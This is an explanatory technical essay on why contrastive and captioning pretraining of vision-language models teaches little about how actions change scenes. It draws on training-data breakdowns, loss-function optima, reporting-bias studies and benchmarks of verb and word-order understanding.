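# Why image-text pretraining leaves vision-language models weak at predicting the effects of actions

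## What are vision-language models trained on, and what is environment dynamics?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text or, in some designs, a score for how well a text fits an image. People use VLMs to caption photographs, read scanned documents and answer questions about pictures. Since 2023 roboticists have also used them as the starting point for programs that control robots, but many of them suspect that a VLM learns which words fit a scene and little about how the scene changes when somebody acts in it.

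A photograph shows a kettle and a blue mug on a kitchen counter. Below them is a half-open drawer, with a wooden spoon propped inside so that its handle sticks up above the rim. A good VLM will list all of this, including the colour of the mug. If someone pushed the drawer, the spoon's handle would catch on the edge of the counter and the drawer would stop halfway. A model asked to predict the result could answer "the drawer is closed" without seeing the picture, since plenty of text mentions pushing drawers shut. A model that names every object but misses the jam has static alignment, meaning it can tell which words fit the still image but not how the scene would change.

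The kitchen example is invented, but measurements are consistent with it. *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (2025) tested VLMs on questions set in simulators. The best model averaged 47.5% on predicting outcomes, far below people.

### How developers build and train a VLM

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a common design with three parts. A vision encoder turns patches of the image into vectors, which are lists of numbers. A connector, here a two-layer network, merges each two-by-two block of vectors into one vector of the length the language model requires. These merged vectors are called visual tokens, a token being the unit of text or image that such models process. The language model takes the visual tokens in one sequence with the words of the question and produces its answer token by token.

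Qwen3-VL's standard vision encoder has about 400 million parameters and its largest language model has 235 billion, so nearly all of the largest model's parameters are in a network that its developers first trained on text alone. A sentence like "pushed drawers close" would come from that network.

Developers usually train the encoder before they join the parts. In contrastive pretraining, the method behind OpenAI's CLIP encoder of 2021, one network encodes images and another encodes texts. The training data are image-text pairs, which are still images with their captions or nearby text. Training raises the score of each true pair above the scores of mismatched ones. The kitchen photograph has to score higher with "kitchen with an open drawer" than with "dog on a beach", the caption of another image in the batch. In *Penguin-VL*, Zhang, Ke and colleagues (2026) object that this objective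 acts on one summary of the whole image and favours coarse categories over fine detail. Such a summary can omit details like the spoon handle.

In captioning pretraining, the model instead receives the image and must predict its text word by word, so "half open" and "blue" each count towards the score if the caption contains them. This method is increasingly used to train vision encoders too. Xiaomi's LLM-Core team, in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), trained a vision encoder from scratch on more than 4 trillion image tokens by attaching it to a small language model and predicting text, with no contrastive step.

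Once the parts are joined, training proceeds in stages. Qwen3-VL's pretraining had four:

| Stage | Parts that training changed | Tokens | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Connector only | 67 billion | Image-caption pairs, visual knowledge, text in images |
| Multimodal pretraining | All | About 1 trillion | Plain text, captions, documents that mix text and images, question answering, a little video |
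| Long-context pretraining | All | About 1 trillion | More plain text, much more video, instructions for multi-step tasks |
| Ultra-long-context adaptation | All | 100 billion | Plain text, long videos and long documents |

The team then fine-tuned the models on about 1.2 million worked examples, a third of them text only. Next, it trained its smaller models to imitate stronger ones. Finally, it used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's good answers and adjusts the model to make similar answers more likely.

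### States, actions and the rule that connects them

What the VLM lacked in the kitchen has a standard formal description. The tutorial *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) defines the state of a world as the condition of everything relevant to the task: the robot, the objects and their surroundings. For the drawer, the state $s$ includes how far it is open, where the spoon is, how stiff the runners are and where the hand is. The photograph is only an observation of that state, and it doesn't show the runners' stiffness. An action $a$ is whatever the agent does next, which in the tutorial can be anything from a motor command to an instruction such as "close the drawer". A transition consists of the state before the action, the action itself and the resulting state $s'$.

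Environment dynamics is the rule that covers all such steps,

$$p(s' \mid s, a),$$

the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. It is a probability because descriptions of a state are never complete. For a gentle push, most of the probability might fall on a jammed drawer. For a hard shove, more of it would fall on a spoon knocked flat and a drawer that shuts. A perfect inventory of the photograph pins down much of $s$ and leaves open how $s'$ depends on $a$.

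Two tasks can test whether a model has learned this rule. In forward prediction, the model gets the open drawer and the push and must predict the state that follows. In action inference, which roboticists also call inverse dynamics, it gets photographs from before and after and must identify the action that came between. *Can VLMs Predict Future States?* (Qiu, Ziser and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning a VLM for action inference is significantly easier than fine-tuning it for forward prediction, which in that study meant producing the next image. The paper likens action inference to captioning because the answer is a short phrase such as "pushed the drawer". A model can therefore learn to identify the push without being able to predict that the drawer will jam.

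In an embodied task, a model acts through a real or simulated body and observes the results. For example, it might control a robot arm to shut a drawer and receive a camera image after each movement. The test is zero-shot if the model has not been trained on that task. A policy chooses the robot's actions based on its observations and instructions. It need not make any forward predictions, and may instead reproduce what human demonstrators did with similar drawers.

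Two kinds of policy recur in this debate. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM that developers have trained further on robot demonstrations until it outputs motor commands. The StarVLA Community (2026), in *StarVLA*, describes the assembly as a backbone, the pretrained model, plus an action head that converts the backbone's internal vectors into movements. A world-action model (WAM) usually starts from a model that generates video, and predicts the future scene along with the actions. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the two roughly as

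$$\text{VLA: } \pi(A_t \mid o_t, \ell_t) \qquad\qquad \text{WAM: } p(O_{t+1:t+k}, A_t \mid o_t, \ell_t),$$

where $o_t$ is the current observation, $\ell_t$ the instruction, $A_t$ a short run of upcoming actions and $O_{t+1:t+k}$ the next $k$ frames. Given the kitchen and "close the drawer", both output arm movements. The WAM also outputs the drawer sliding, or stopping against the spoon, and its training penalises a wrong picture of that as well as a wrong movement. A basic VLA's robot training penalises only the movement.

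### The argument and its three parts

Many recent robotics papers open with this argument in similar words. *World Pilot* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2026), whose system feeds a WAM's predictions into a VLA, states that image-text pretraining cannot supply "a model of how a scene evolves under action". *Atomic-WAM* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which joins a VLM to a WAM, makes the milder claim that such pretraining "primarily emphasizes visual-semantic alignment rather than action-conditioned temporal dynamics". Both papers use the claim as a premise to motivate a remedy, and their experiments are not designed to isolate it.

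Statements like these bundle together three claims, which can be true or false separately.

VLM backbones are trained "predominantly on static image–text pairs", according to *IronMan* (2026), so they receive little direct training on how scenes change over time. A photograph of a half-open drawer, for example, does not show whether the drawer is opening, closing or at rest. Adding video would supply the missing motion, but the lack of motion is not the only problem.

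Another explanation is that the objective rewards matching visual input to text. Even if the training set contains a clip of the drawer closing, a model can produce the caption "a person closes a drawer" from the hand, the drawer and the first and last frames, without representing where the spoon went. *Atomic-WAM* emphasizes this explanation, and *ZimaBlue* (2026) lists both video-language and image-text objectives as training that leaves a policy without an explicit model of how the scene changes under action. On this view, captioned video provides only limited help, and the training task has to require predicting the next state.

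The remaining claim is that the training data lacks a record of actions. The $a$ in $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is missing from a photograph, and largely from a video too. A clip may show a hand and a moving drawer, but it comes with no record of force or direction. Proponents disagree on this point. Lin and colleagues hold that video contains action-conditioned change "by construction", which is reasonable when a hand is in plain view but less so when the cause is out of frame or force matters. Kadam and Parsa report a stricter view from the developers of UniWAM, another WAM, who hold that a VLA's only training signal about physics is the robot actions themselves.

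If that is right, the models have little data from which to learn dynamics. Kadam and Parsa put the robot data behind π0, a VLA from 2024, at about 10,000 hours. In *Igniting VLMs toward the Embodied Space*, Zhai, Liu and colleagues (2025) call data that align vision, language and action scarce and heterogeneous. They also blame mismatches that have little to do with dynamics, such as the fisheye lenses and first-person views of robot cameras, which produce images quite unlike web photographs. A robot that fumbles the drawer may be failing because of these mismatches rather than a poor grasp of dynamics.

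### What current models learn from

The claim that training data is static is the easiest of the three to check, because several developers publish what went into their models. The label has always been reasonable, and it fits some recent models closely. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) reports that captions remain the main source of visual ability in VLMs. General captions make up 64% of the roughly 121 million samples in Penguin-VL's pretraining data. Its developers also used video in pretraining, including first-person recordings and cooking clips, but they extracted single frames and treated them as photographs. They trained the model on video itself only during fine-tuning.

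Qwen3-VL, by contrast, was also trained on video, including instructional clips, films and first-person recordings. Its data also included interleaved documents, web pages and books that keep text and images in their original order. An illustrated recipe can happen to resemble a transition when a sentence saying what the cook did sits between two pictures. Narrated how-to videos do this more reliably. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) says that constantly pairing actions with phrases such as "tighten the screw" gives models a weak grounding in procedures that still images can hardly provide. It adds that some models trained on video can describe what will probably happen next in a clip.

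By September 2026 the balance had moved further. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Omni*, gives token counts for its main multimodal pretraining stage:

| Kind of data | Tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|
| Text | 1.1 |
| Audio | 0.7 |
| Still images | 0.35 |
| Video | 0.15 |
| Video with audio | 0.3 |

Still images make up about a seventh of the total and roughly half of the visual data, depending on how much of the last row is audio. Token counts can overstate the share of video, since one short clip can use many tokens, and the vision encoder came from an earlier model that had its own training. Even so, "static" describes only part of the training data. World Pilot, which argues that this data is static, itself uses Qwen3-VL as its backbone, a model already trained on a good deal of video.

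The claim about the objective holds up much better after this shift. Qwen3-VL takes in video but produces only text, so when it trains on a clip it learns to predict captions, timestamps and answers, never the next frame. Some of the text concerns actions. The Qwen Team labelled objects as "graspable" or "pressable" and wrote questions such as what to move first to reach a book behind a monitor. These labels and questions go beyond naming things, but they still attach words about actions to a single picture, with no second picture to show the action's result.

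Qwen3-VL's data also include recorded actions, in multi-step sequences of a program operating desktop, phone and web interfaces. These sequences contain full transitions, such as a screen, a click and the screen that follows. Reinforcement learning adds more transitions, produced by the model's own actions. Xiaomi's team spent $2.6 million on this stage for the larger MiMo-V2.6 model, in environments for coding, general office-style work, visual tasks and cybersecurity. But the actions in such training mostly change a screen or a set of files. Neither Xiaomi's team nor the Qwen Team, for Qwen3-VL, lists pretraining data that pair motor commands with their effects on physical objects.

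## Why would matching images to captions not teach what actions do?

A training objective determines what a model would learn with perfect optimisation and unlimited data and capacity. Theorists have derived this ideal model for both contrastive and captioning pretraining. In both cases, it captures which texts go with which images, and its formula includes neither an action nor a next state. A model could still learn something about what actions do from this pretraining, because real captions and photographs carry some traces of it.

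### The two losses and the models that minimise them

A loss is the number that training reduces. The usual contrastive loss is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). In the form that CLIP uses, a batch holds $K$ image-text pairs, and a score $g(x, y)$ measures how well the vector for image $x$ agrees with the vector for text $y$. For each image, the model has to pick out the true text from the $K$ texts in the batch:

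$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \frac{e^{g(x_i, y_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{g(x_i, y_j)}}$$

The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the true text, so the loss is zero when that probability is 1. CLIP adds a symmetric term, in which the model picks out the true image for each text.

Bayes' rule gives the best possible score. One text in the batch came from $p(y \mid x)$, the distribution of texts that accompany image $x$. The others came from $p(y)$, the distribution of texts in general. The probability that text $i$ is the true one is therefore

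$$\frac{p(y_i \mid x)/p(y_i)}{\sum_{j} p(y_j \mid x)/p(y_j)},$$

and the model's fraction equals this when

$$g^*(x,y) = \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)} + c(x).$$

The term $c(x)$ is the same for every text that competes for the image, so it cancels. *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) writes the optimum in this form, and the mirror-image term in CLIP's loss reduces $c(x)$ to a single constant. Suppose the caption "a half-open drawer" accompanies the kitchen photograph 200 times as often as it does photographs in general. Its ideal score is $\ln 200$, or about 5.3, plus the constant. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) stresses that InfoNCE recovers the ratio only up to an unknown factor. The score can rank captions for a picture, but it does not give the probability of any of them.

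Captioning pretraining does aim at that probability. Its loss adds up the model's surprise at each token of the true text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{caption}} = -\sum_{t} \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it, and $q$ is the model's probability. The average loss is lowest when $q(y \mid x)$ equals the true distribution $p(y \mid x)$. Any other distribution raises the average loss by its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true one.

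Both optima are functions of pictures and texts alone. Roboticists who want a network to learn dynamics use losses with different ingredients. Ma, Song and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models for Embodied AI*, list several, of which the simplest trains forward prediction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forward}} = \sum_{t} \lVert s_{t+1} - f(s_t, a_t) \rVert^2$$

Here $f$ is the network, and the loss is the squared error in its prediction. In image-text training, by contrast, an action can appear only as a word in $y$, and a next state appears only if the picture or caption happens to include it.

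The contrastive form itself is not the obstacle. Van den Oord and colleagues didn't pair pictures with captions at all. In their speech experiments, the model took in a stretch of a recording and had to pick out what came up to 120 milliseconds later from a set of wrong continuations. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) comes closer still to the rule $p(s' \mid s, a)$. In that paper, a state and an action take the place of the image, and a state $s_f$ that the agent reaches later takes the place of the text. The ideal score becomes

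$$\log \frac{p(s_f \mid s, a)}{p(s_f)} - \log c(s,a),$$

which does contain the effects of actions. There is a catch even here. The arbitrary term $c(s,a)$ can vary with the action, so the action with the highest score need not be the one most likely to reach the goal, and the paper adds a penalty to keep that variation small. Still, it follows that InfoNCE could teach a good deal about dynamics if each pair were a recorded transition. A photograph and its caption seldom amount to one.

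### When recognising objects is enough

The formulas describe a perfect model, but a real model first learns whatever lowers the loss most. A small calculation shows how little of the contrastive loss may depend on actions.

In a batch of 1,000 image-caption pairs, a scorer that recognises only objects might give a caption 15 points if its objects match the picture and none otherwise. One photograph shows a woman with her hand on a drawer, and its caption is "a woman opening a drawer". If the other 999 captions are about dogs, beaches and birthday cakes, the loss on this image is $\ln(1 + 999e^{-15})$, or about 0.0003. If one of those 999 is instead "a woman closing a drawer", both drawer captions get 15 points, the scorer splits its probability evenly between them, and the loss rises to about $\ln 2$, or 0.69.

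| Case | Loss |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random among 1,000 captions | 6.9 |
| Objects-only scorer, no rival caption with the same objects | 0.0003 |
| Objects-only scorer, one rival that differs only in the action | 0.69 |
| Objects-only scorer, average if 1% of images have such a rival | 0.007 |

Learning to recognise objects reduces the loss from 6.9 to 0.007. Learning to tell opening from closing would reduce it by at most 0.007 more, about a thousandth as much, so training does little to teach the model that distinction.

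The 1% is an assumption that depends on batch size. It corresponds to roughly one such rival caption per 100,000. In a batch of 30,000, an image would have 0.3 of them on average, and the loss from ignoring actions would rise to about 0.2, which is no longer negligible. Developers can also add rivals deliberately by changing one word in a caption. Captioning pretraining avoids the problem because it involves no competing captions. Whenever the true text names the action, a model that cannot tell opening from closing incurs a loss of about 0.69 on that word.

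*Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues, 2024) supports the basic mechanism with an experiment. The researchers gave every image in two captioned photo collections its own number, pasting the digits onto the image and adding them to the end of its captions while leaving everything else in place. They fine-tuned CLIP on these pairs and trained a smaller contrastive model, VSE++, from scratch. Both models matched images to captions perfectly when the test pairs also had numbers. Without the numbers, VSE++'s score fell to zero, and CLIP did worse than before its fine-tuning. Putting numbers on only the images or only the captions, where they could not help with matching, did not harm CLIP's performance, so the digits weren't simply interfering with matching.

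A serial number is a far cleaner cue than "drawer" or "dog", so the collapse was extreme. When Bleeker and colleagues drew the numbers from a smaller range, so that many pairs shared one, the damage shrank. The result is therefore good evidence that contrastive training can stop at the easiest sufficient cue, but we can infer little from it about how much such training discards in ordinary data. One remedy they tried, requiring the text encoder's vector to contain enough to reconstruct the caption's meaning, reduced the damage but did not remove it.

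*Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) also proves that the objective permits this kind of blindness, under idealised assumptions that include infinitely many training pairs. The proof concerns text encoders that cannot tell a caption from a version with two words swapped, one word replaced or one word added. Such an encoder could not distinguish "a bulb in the grass" from "grass in a bulb", yet some of these encoders align with the images as well as a correct encoder does. Replacing "opening" with "closing" is the same general kind of edit. The theorem establishes only that such encoders exist, so tests of verbs and changes of state are needed to find out whether training produces them.

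### Two worlds with the same photographs

The problem so far has been that training only weakly rewards learning information that the captions do contain. If the image-caption pairs contain nothing about an action's effect, a stronger reward or more such pairs won't help.

Imagine a world in which the red button beside a steel door opens it, and another in which the same button locks it. In both worlds people take the same photographs and write the same captions, such as "a red button next to a steel door". Call the distributions of image-text pairs in the two worlds $p_A(x,y)$ and $p_B(x,y)$. Both ideal models depend on that distribution and nothing else, so

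$$p_A(x,y) = p_B(x,y) \;\Rightarrow\; g^*_A = g^*_B \;\text{ and }\; p_A(y \mid x) = p_B(y \mid x),$$

even though

$$p_A(\text{open} \mid s, \text{press}) = 1 \;\text{ and }\; p_B(\text{open} \mid s, \text{press}) = 0.$$

The ideal model gives the same answer in both worlds when asked what the button does, so a confident answer must be wrong in one of them. In statistical terms, the data do not identify the dynamics, and a billion more pairs of the same kind would not change that.

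The argument is valid, but it assumes that the two worlds look the same, and in practice they would not. Where the button opens the door, some photographs will show a finger on the button and the door ajar, and some signs will read "press to exit". The effects of actions affect which scenes exist to be photographed. For example, there may be shards on a kitchen floor because someone dropped a glass.

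Such traces narrow down the possible dynamics but don't determine them. If half of all photographs of a particular drawer show it open, people might move it every minute or once a year, because the split is the same whenever opening and closing are equally likely. Biologists face a similar difficulty when they sequence the RNA of single cells, because sequencing destroys each cell and they can't watch it develop. *Integrating Dynamical Systems Modeling with Spatiotemporal scRNA-Seq Data Analysis* describes how they still put cells from a single snapshot into a plausible order in time, using the overall shape of the data or prior biological knowledge. Snapshots can therefore support conclusions about change if the necessary assumptions come from another source, which for a VLM would most obviously be text.

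A related theorem concerns the state rather than the rule. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, model an image as the product of many underlying variables, such as shape, colour and size, only some of which the captions mention. They prove that the ideal image encoder depends only on variables that the captions describe reliably. More data doesn't restore the rest if it is captioned in the same way. In the kitchen drawer example, if captions never mention that a handle sticks up above a rim, the image's vector need not contain that information. A model working from that vector could have learned the rule about obstructed drawers perfectly and still fail to predict that the drawer will jam.

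In a simulation with ten such variables, Cai and colleagues could recover the reported ones almost perfectly from the learned vectors, but the omitted ones hardly at all. They found a similar pattern with real photographs of simple objects. But when the variables depended on one another, some of the omitted ones became partly predictable from the rest, as they presumably would in a kitchen. The proof also applies to a simplified version of the contrastive loss, which may have a different optimum from the actual loss. In both the theorem and the simulation, the encoder's output has exactly as many dimensions as there are reported variables, so there is no room for anything else. Real encoders have hundreds of dimensions, and at least some of these probably hold information that captions leave out.

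### What people leave out of captions

Researchers can measure how much captions omit. People rarely state what their audience already knows, and the resulting gap between the world and descriptions of it is called reporting bias.

*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) documented reporting bias in about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times, so a program that took these counts at face value would conclude that murder is more common than breathing. "Was late" appeared about fifteen times as often as "was on time". Gordon and Van Durme trace the pattern to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, according to which speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more.

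Writers tend to leave out the consequences of actions when they are obvious. To take one of Gordon and Van Durme's examples, people rarely write "I paid for the book and then I owned it", because the second half is certain. A writer might add "It was totalled" after "I crashed my car" because a crash can end in several ways. Gordon and Van Durme suggest that some knowledge hardly ever reaches text because people acquire it by handling things before they can speak. One of their examples is that nobody can grab what is out of reach, which is useful knowledge for controlling a robot arm. They measured this kind of omission for single words but could not do the same for outcomes, because an action and its result often appear in different sentences.

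*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) measured how often captions describe a relation in time that is visible in the image. The researchers searched the training data of several VLMs for "before" and "after", then read samples of the hits to see how many described such a relation. They estimated the share at about 0.2% of captions in LAION-2B, a collection of web images with their accompanying text, and 0.1% in COCO, a widely used set of photographs captioned by paid annotators. By comparison, the word "black" occurs in 3.2% of LAION captions. Their example of what captions leave out is a photograph of a boy throwing a ball, where hardly anyone would add that the ball will then fall.

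COCO's figure has a further cause. Its instructions told annotators not to describe things that might have happened in the future or past. To separate habit from instructions, Kamath and colleagues asked people to caption the same 100 COCO photographs under four different sets of instructions, and counted the captions that described counts or relations in time:

| Instructions | Captions with a count | Captions with a relation in time |
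|---|---|---|
| COCO | 23 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 38 | 0 |
| PixMo | 43 | 1 |
| Written for the experiment, asking for both | 39 | 44 |

The instructions for LLaVA-1.5, a VLM, and PixMo, a captioning project, ask for counts and positions but not for anything about time. The jump from almost nothing to 44 shows that people can easily supply this information from a still photograph but by default do not. Length isn't the obstacle either, since no caption described a relation in time when Kamath and colleagues required at least 50 words for 50 of the photographs.

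They also tested models on 200 photographs, each with a choice between a "before" caption and an "after" caption. As the theory would predict, contrastive models trained on LAION scored between 51.5% and 59%, where guessing gives 50%, and neither larger models nor more data improved on that. But OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 95% and its o1 model 97%. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what data produced those scores, so they don't refute the explanation. They show that the explanation applies to a particular kind of training data, and that general-purpose VLMs had largely solved this test by 2024.

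The search behind the 0.2% figure shows that captions rarely spell out sequences, but it does not measure how often they mention actions. "Before" and "after" are a narrow sample of the language of change. "A boy throwing a ball" names an action without using either word. A caption such as "the team before the match" counts as a relation in time, even though it contains no information about what any action does.

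### What captions, photographs and text do contain

Captions mention actions fairly often. *Describing Common Human Visual Actions in Images* (2015) used a dictionary of English verbs and COCO's captions to list about 140 everyday actions that a viewer can recognise in a photograph. Its dataset marks who is doing what in 10,000 COCO images. Photographs routinely catch people halfway through an action, so image-text pairs are not entirely static.

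But a model can learn to name an action in progress without learning its outcome, especially when the actions common in photographs change the scene little from one moment to the next. *HL Dataset* (2023) added captions about the action and the reason for it to COCO images, because COCO's own captions concentrate on objects. The most common verbs were *play*, *ski*, *surf* and *skateboard*, followed by general ones like *hold*, *walk* and *sit*. Most of these describe activities that go on for a while. A second later, the skier is still skiing and the picture looks much the same. Actions that matter to a robot, such as pushing a drawer shut or tipping a glass, change the scene within a moment. A photograph usually shows only the moment before such an action, the action itself or the result.

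Some image-caption pairs record both an action and its result, such as a photo of a cracked phone captioned "dropped it on the stairs." An ideal captioning model would learn $p(y \mid x)$ for these captions too, and so would learn to associate cracked phones with stories about dropping. But this is an inference from a visible result to a reported cause. Forward prediction goes in the opposite direction, from an intact phone on the edge of a step to the crack. A model could in principle reverse the relation, but the loss doesn't require it to.

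Text alone is a much richer source of information about what actions do, and reporting bias does not hide everything people take for granted. Gordon and Van Durme point out that people reveal their expectations when events contradict them. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" is worth writing only because dropped glasses usually break, and "Sally crashed her car into a tree but wasn't hurt" implies that such crashes normally hurt people. People also reveal assumptions in passing, as when "I forgot the money to buy groceries" implies that groceries cost money. Since a VLM's language model is usually trained on such text before the VLM is trained on images, an argument about image-text pairs can show at most that the pairs did not teach the consequences of actions, not that the VLM lacks knowledge of them.

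The deepest objection is that a model might be able to learn about causes just by watching. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has argued that a system fitted to observed data learns only associations, whatever its objective, and so cannot reason about actions. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) reply in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that data a model receives passively need not be purely observational. For example, a model trained on scientific papers receives the results of experiments that other people ran.

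Lampinen and colleagues supported this with a set of small experiments. In one, each episode had five variables, A to E, with a new pattern of causal links between them. An expert program set each variable in turn to see what changed, then used what it had found to push a chosen variable as high as possible. A neural network learned only to imitate the expert's recorded actions. In every training episode, D had no influence on E, direct or indirect. The network was then tested by acting for itself in episodes where E depended mainly on D. It ran its experiments, found the link and earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices also matched the expert's much better than simple rules based on correlation did.

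A further experiment used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model that DeepMind had trained only to predict text. The model had to find out which property of some objects (colour, shape or texture) earned a reward. After four worked examples involving two of the properties, it could handle the third, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. This result matters for image-text data because the text often explains what the picture doesn't show. For example, a caption that reads "press to exit" is enough to distinguish the two button worlds.

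These results also expose a gap in the two-worlds argument. The ideal model is identical in both worlds, so it can't know beforehand what the button does. But it could still have learned to press an unfamiliar button once and look at what happens, which would give it the right answer in either world. So the argument rules out fixed knowledge of the button's effect, but not an ability to find out. That ability can help a robot that has a camera and time for a trial push, but not one that has to get a full glass of water across the room on the first attempt.

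Lampinen and colleagues trained their network on passive data that included interventions and their results, so they did not show that any passive data will do. The network also had to be able to act at test time, because watching alone was not enough. Their causal systems had a handful of variables and no feedback loops, and they say that active learning can be much more effective. Image-text pairs poorly meet the main condition, that the data include interventions and their results. The text in a VLM's training data is full of reported interventions, from recipes to accounts of fixing software, but a picture of the scene before an action seldom comes with a picture of the scene after it.

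*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent can reliably achieve goals that take several steps, its behaviour determines an approximate model of $p(s' \mid s, a)$ for its environment. The approximation improves as the agent becomes more reliable or its goals become longer. The theorem guarantees nothing useful for goals that take only one step, and it doesn't apply at all to matching images to captions, which involves no steps or goals in an environment. A model trained to match images to captions could therefore learn dynamics but doesn't have to.

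Roboticists tend to claim more than this supports. *mimic-video* (2025), which builds a robot policy on a video model, says that the burden of learning physical dynamics "falls entirely on the post-training stage". "Entirely" is too strong, because a lot of text describes what happens when people push, drop and spill things. *IronMan*'s milder wording, "little direct supervision", is easier to defend.

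The claim is defensible if it is limited to visual grounding, the link between what a scene looks like and what a particular action would do to it. A VLM may well have been trained on text about drawers jamming when something sticks out of them, and it may recognise the spoon. But image-text pretraining includes few examples that connect the two by showing a handle at that height under that counter together with what happened when somebody pushed.

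## Do image-text models encode actions and changes of state?

Since 2021, researchers have tested whether image-text models can tell opening from closing. Each test, called a probe, depends on a single detail, such as a verb. The earliest probes used captions of single photographs, and later ones cover the states of objects and the direction of a change in a video. None of them requires a prediction, but a model that confuses a whole apple with a sliced one is unlikely to work out what a knife does.

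### Word order, relations and verbs

*Probing Image-Language Transformers for Verb Understanding* (Hendricks and Nematzadeh, 2021) introduced SVO-Probes, a dataset of about 48,000 image-sentence pairs covering 421 verbs. For example, a sentence about a girl lying on grass is paired with a photograph that matches it and with others in which the subject, verb or object is wrong, such as one of a girl sitting on grass. The model must judge whether each pair matches. The main model tested averaged 73.4% when the object was wrong, 67.0% when the subject was wrong and 60.8% when the verb was wrong, where guessing gives 50%. It mostly erred by accepting mismatched pairs, and rejected only 27.8% of the photographs with a wrong verb. All seven variants of the model did worst on verbs, regardless of how often the words had appeared in training.

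Caption quality made a large difference. The main model had learned from three million web images and their attached text. When Hendricks and Nematzadeh trained the same architecture on the much smaller, hand-captioned COCO, it rejected 55.5% of the wrong verbs. They suggest that web captions that only loosely match their images teach a model to accept loose matches. The verbs they list as hard include *break*, *burn*, *crash* and *cut*, which all describe a change to the object, but also *argue* and *buy*.

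*Beyond Image-Text Matching* (2024) questions the conclusion that these models are weak on verbs. Its test masks the verb in a true caption and checks whether the right word is among the model's five best guesses. This avoids the bias towards accepting every image-caption pair, but the rest of the caption offers strong clues to the verb. For example, *rides* is a good guess for the gap between "man" and "horse" even without the photograph.

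*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models use word order when matching captions to photographs. Each of its 400 items has two photographs and two captions made of the same words. In one item, the captions differ in whether the person with the ponytail is packing things or buying them. A model passes an item only if both true pairings score higher than both false ones. Random guessing would pass one item in six. People passed 85.5% of the items, CLIP passed 8%, and the best model passed 14.5%.

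Scores below chance suggest that something systematic is wrong. If a model prefers one caption whatever the photograph, it fails the item even when the photograph moves its scores in the right direction. Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, therefore compared the two possible ways of pairing everything up. Under their rule a model passes if

$$s(I_1,C_1)+s(I_2,C_2) > s(I_1,C_2)+s(I_2,C_1),$$

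where $s$ is the score of an image with a caption. A fixed preference for one caption adds the same amount to both sides and cancels. SigLIP, a contrastive model like CLIP, rose from 10.25% to 67%, and GPT-4.1 rose from 69.75% to 91.38%.

Guessing passes half the items under this rule, so 67% suggests only a little sensitivity to word order. Zhu and colleagues present 91.38% as the first result above human level. But the people in the original study judged one image with one caption at a time, so they could not use the fact that each photograph has exactly one partner. GPT-4.1's 69.75% is fairer to compare with their 85.5%. Open models score similarly, with *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (2026) reporting 66.0%. The gap on word order has therefore mostly closed for VLMs that generate text.

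Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, built a much larger test, ARO, with more than 50,000 cases. In one, the model must choose between "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". On relations expressed by verbs, CLIP got 61% and another VLM, BLIP, got 56%, against 50% for guessing. They also shuffled the words of every caption in two standard collections and found that most models still matched captions to photographs nearly as well. This is direct evidence that matching ordinary captions requires little beyond a list of the things in the picture.

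NegCLIP is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on COCO with a harder matching task. Each training batch included similar photographs and false captions that swapped parts of the true ones. This raised accuracy on ARO's relations test from 63% to 81%. The training images were all photographs, so the gain did not come from motion.

The size of that gain is less certain. *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning* notes that a later benchmark, SugarCrepe, found biases in how ARO constructs its false captions. A model can reject a caption in which grass eats a horse, for example, without using the image. *Where Does Composition Break?* (Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues, 2026) balanced its captions so that text-only models scored no better than chance, and changed a single object, attribute or relation at a time. When short captions isolated that one detail, NegCLIP got 72.8% right and CLIP 69.5%. Much of the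 18-point gain on ARO therefore seems specific to the kind of swap NegCLIP was trained on.

Gandhi and colleagues also tested four recent VLMs that generate text, including Qwen3-VL-8B. These recognised individual details substantially better than the contrastive models did, and their accuracy fell less when the same detail appeared in a full caption. That fits the earlier argument that captioning penalises a wrong verb directly. But these models have far larger language networks and different training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training loss.

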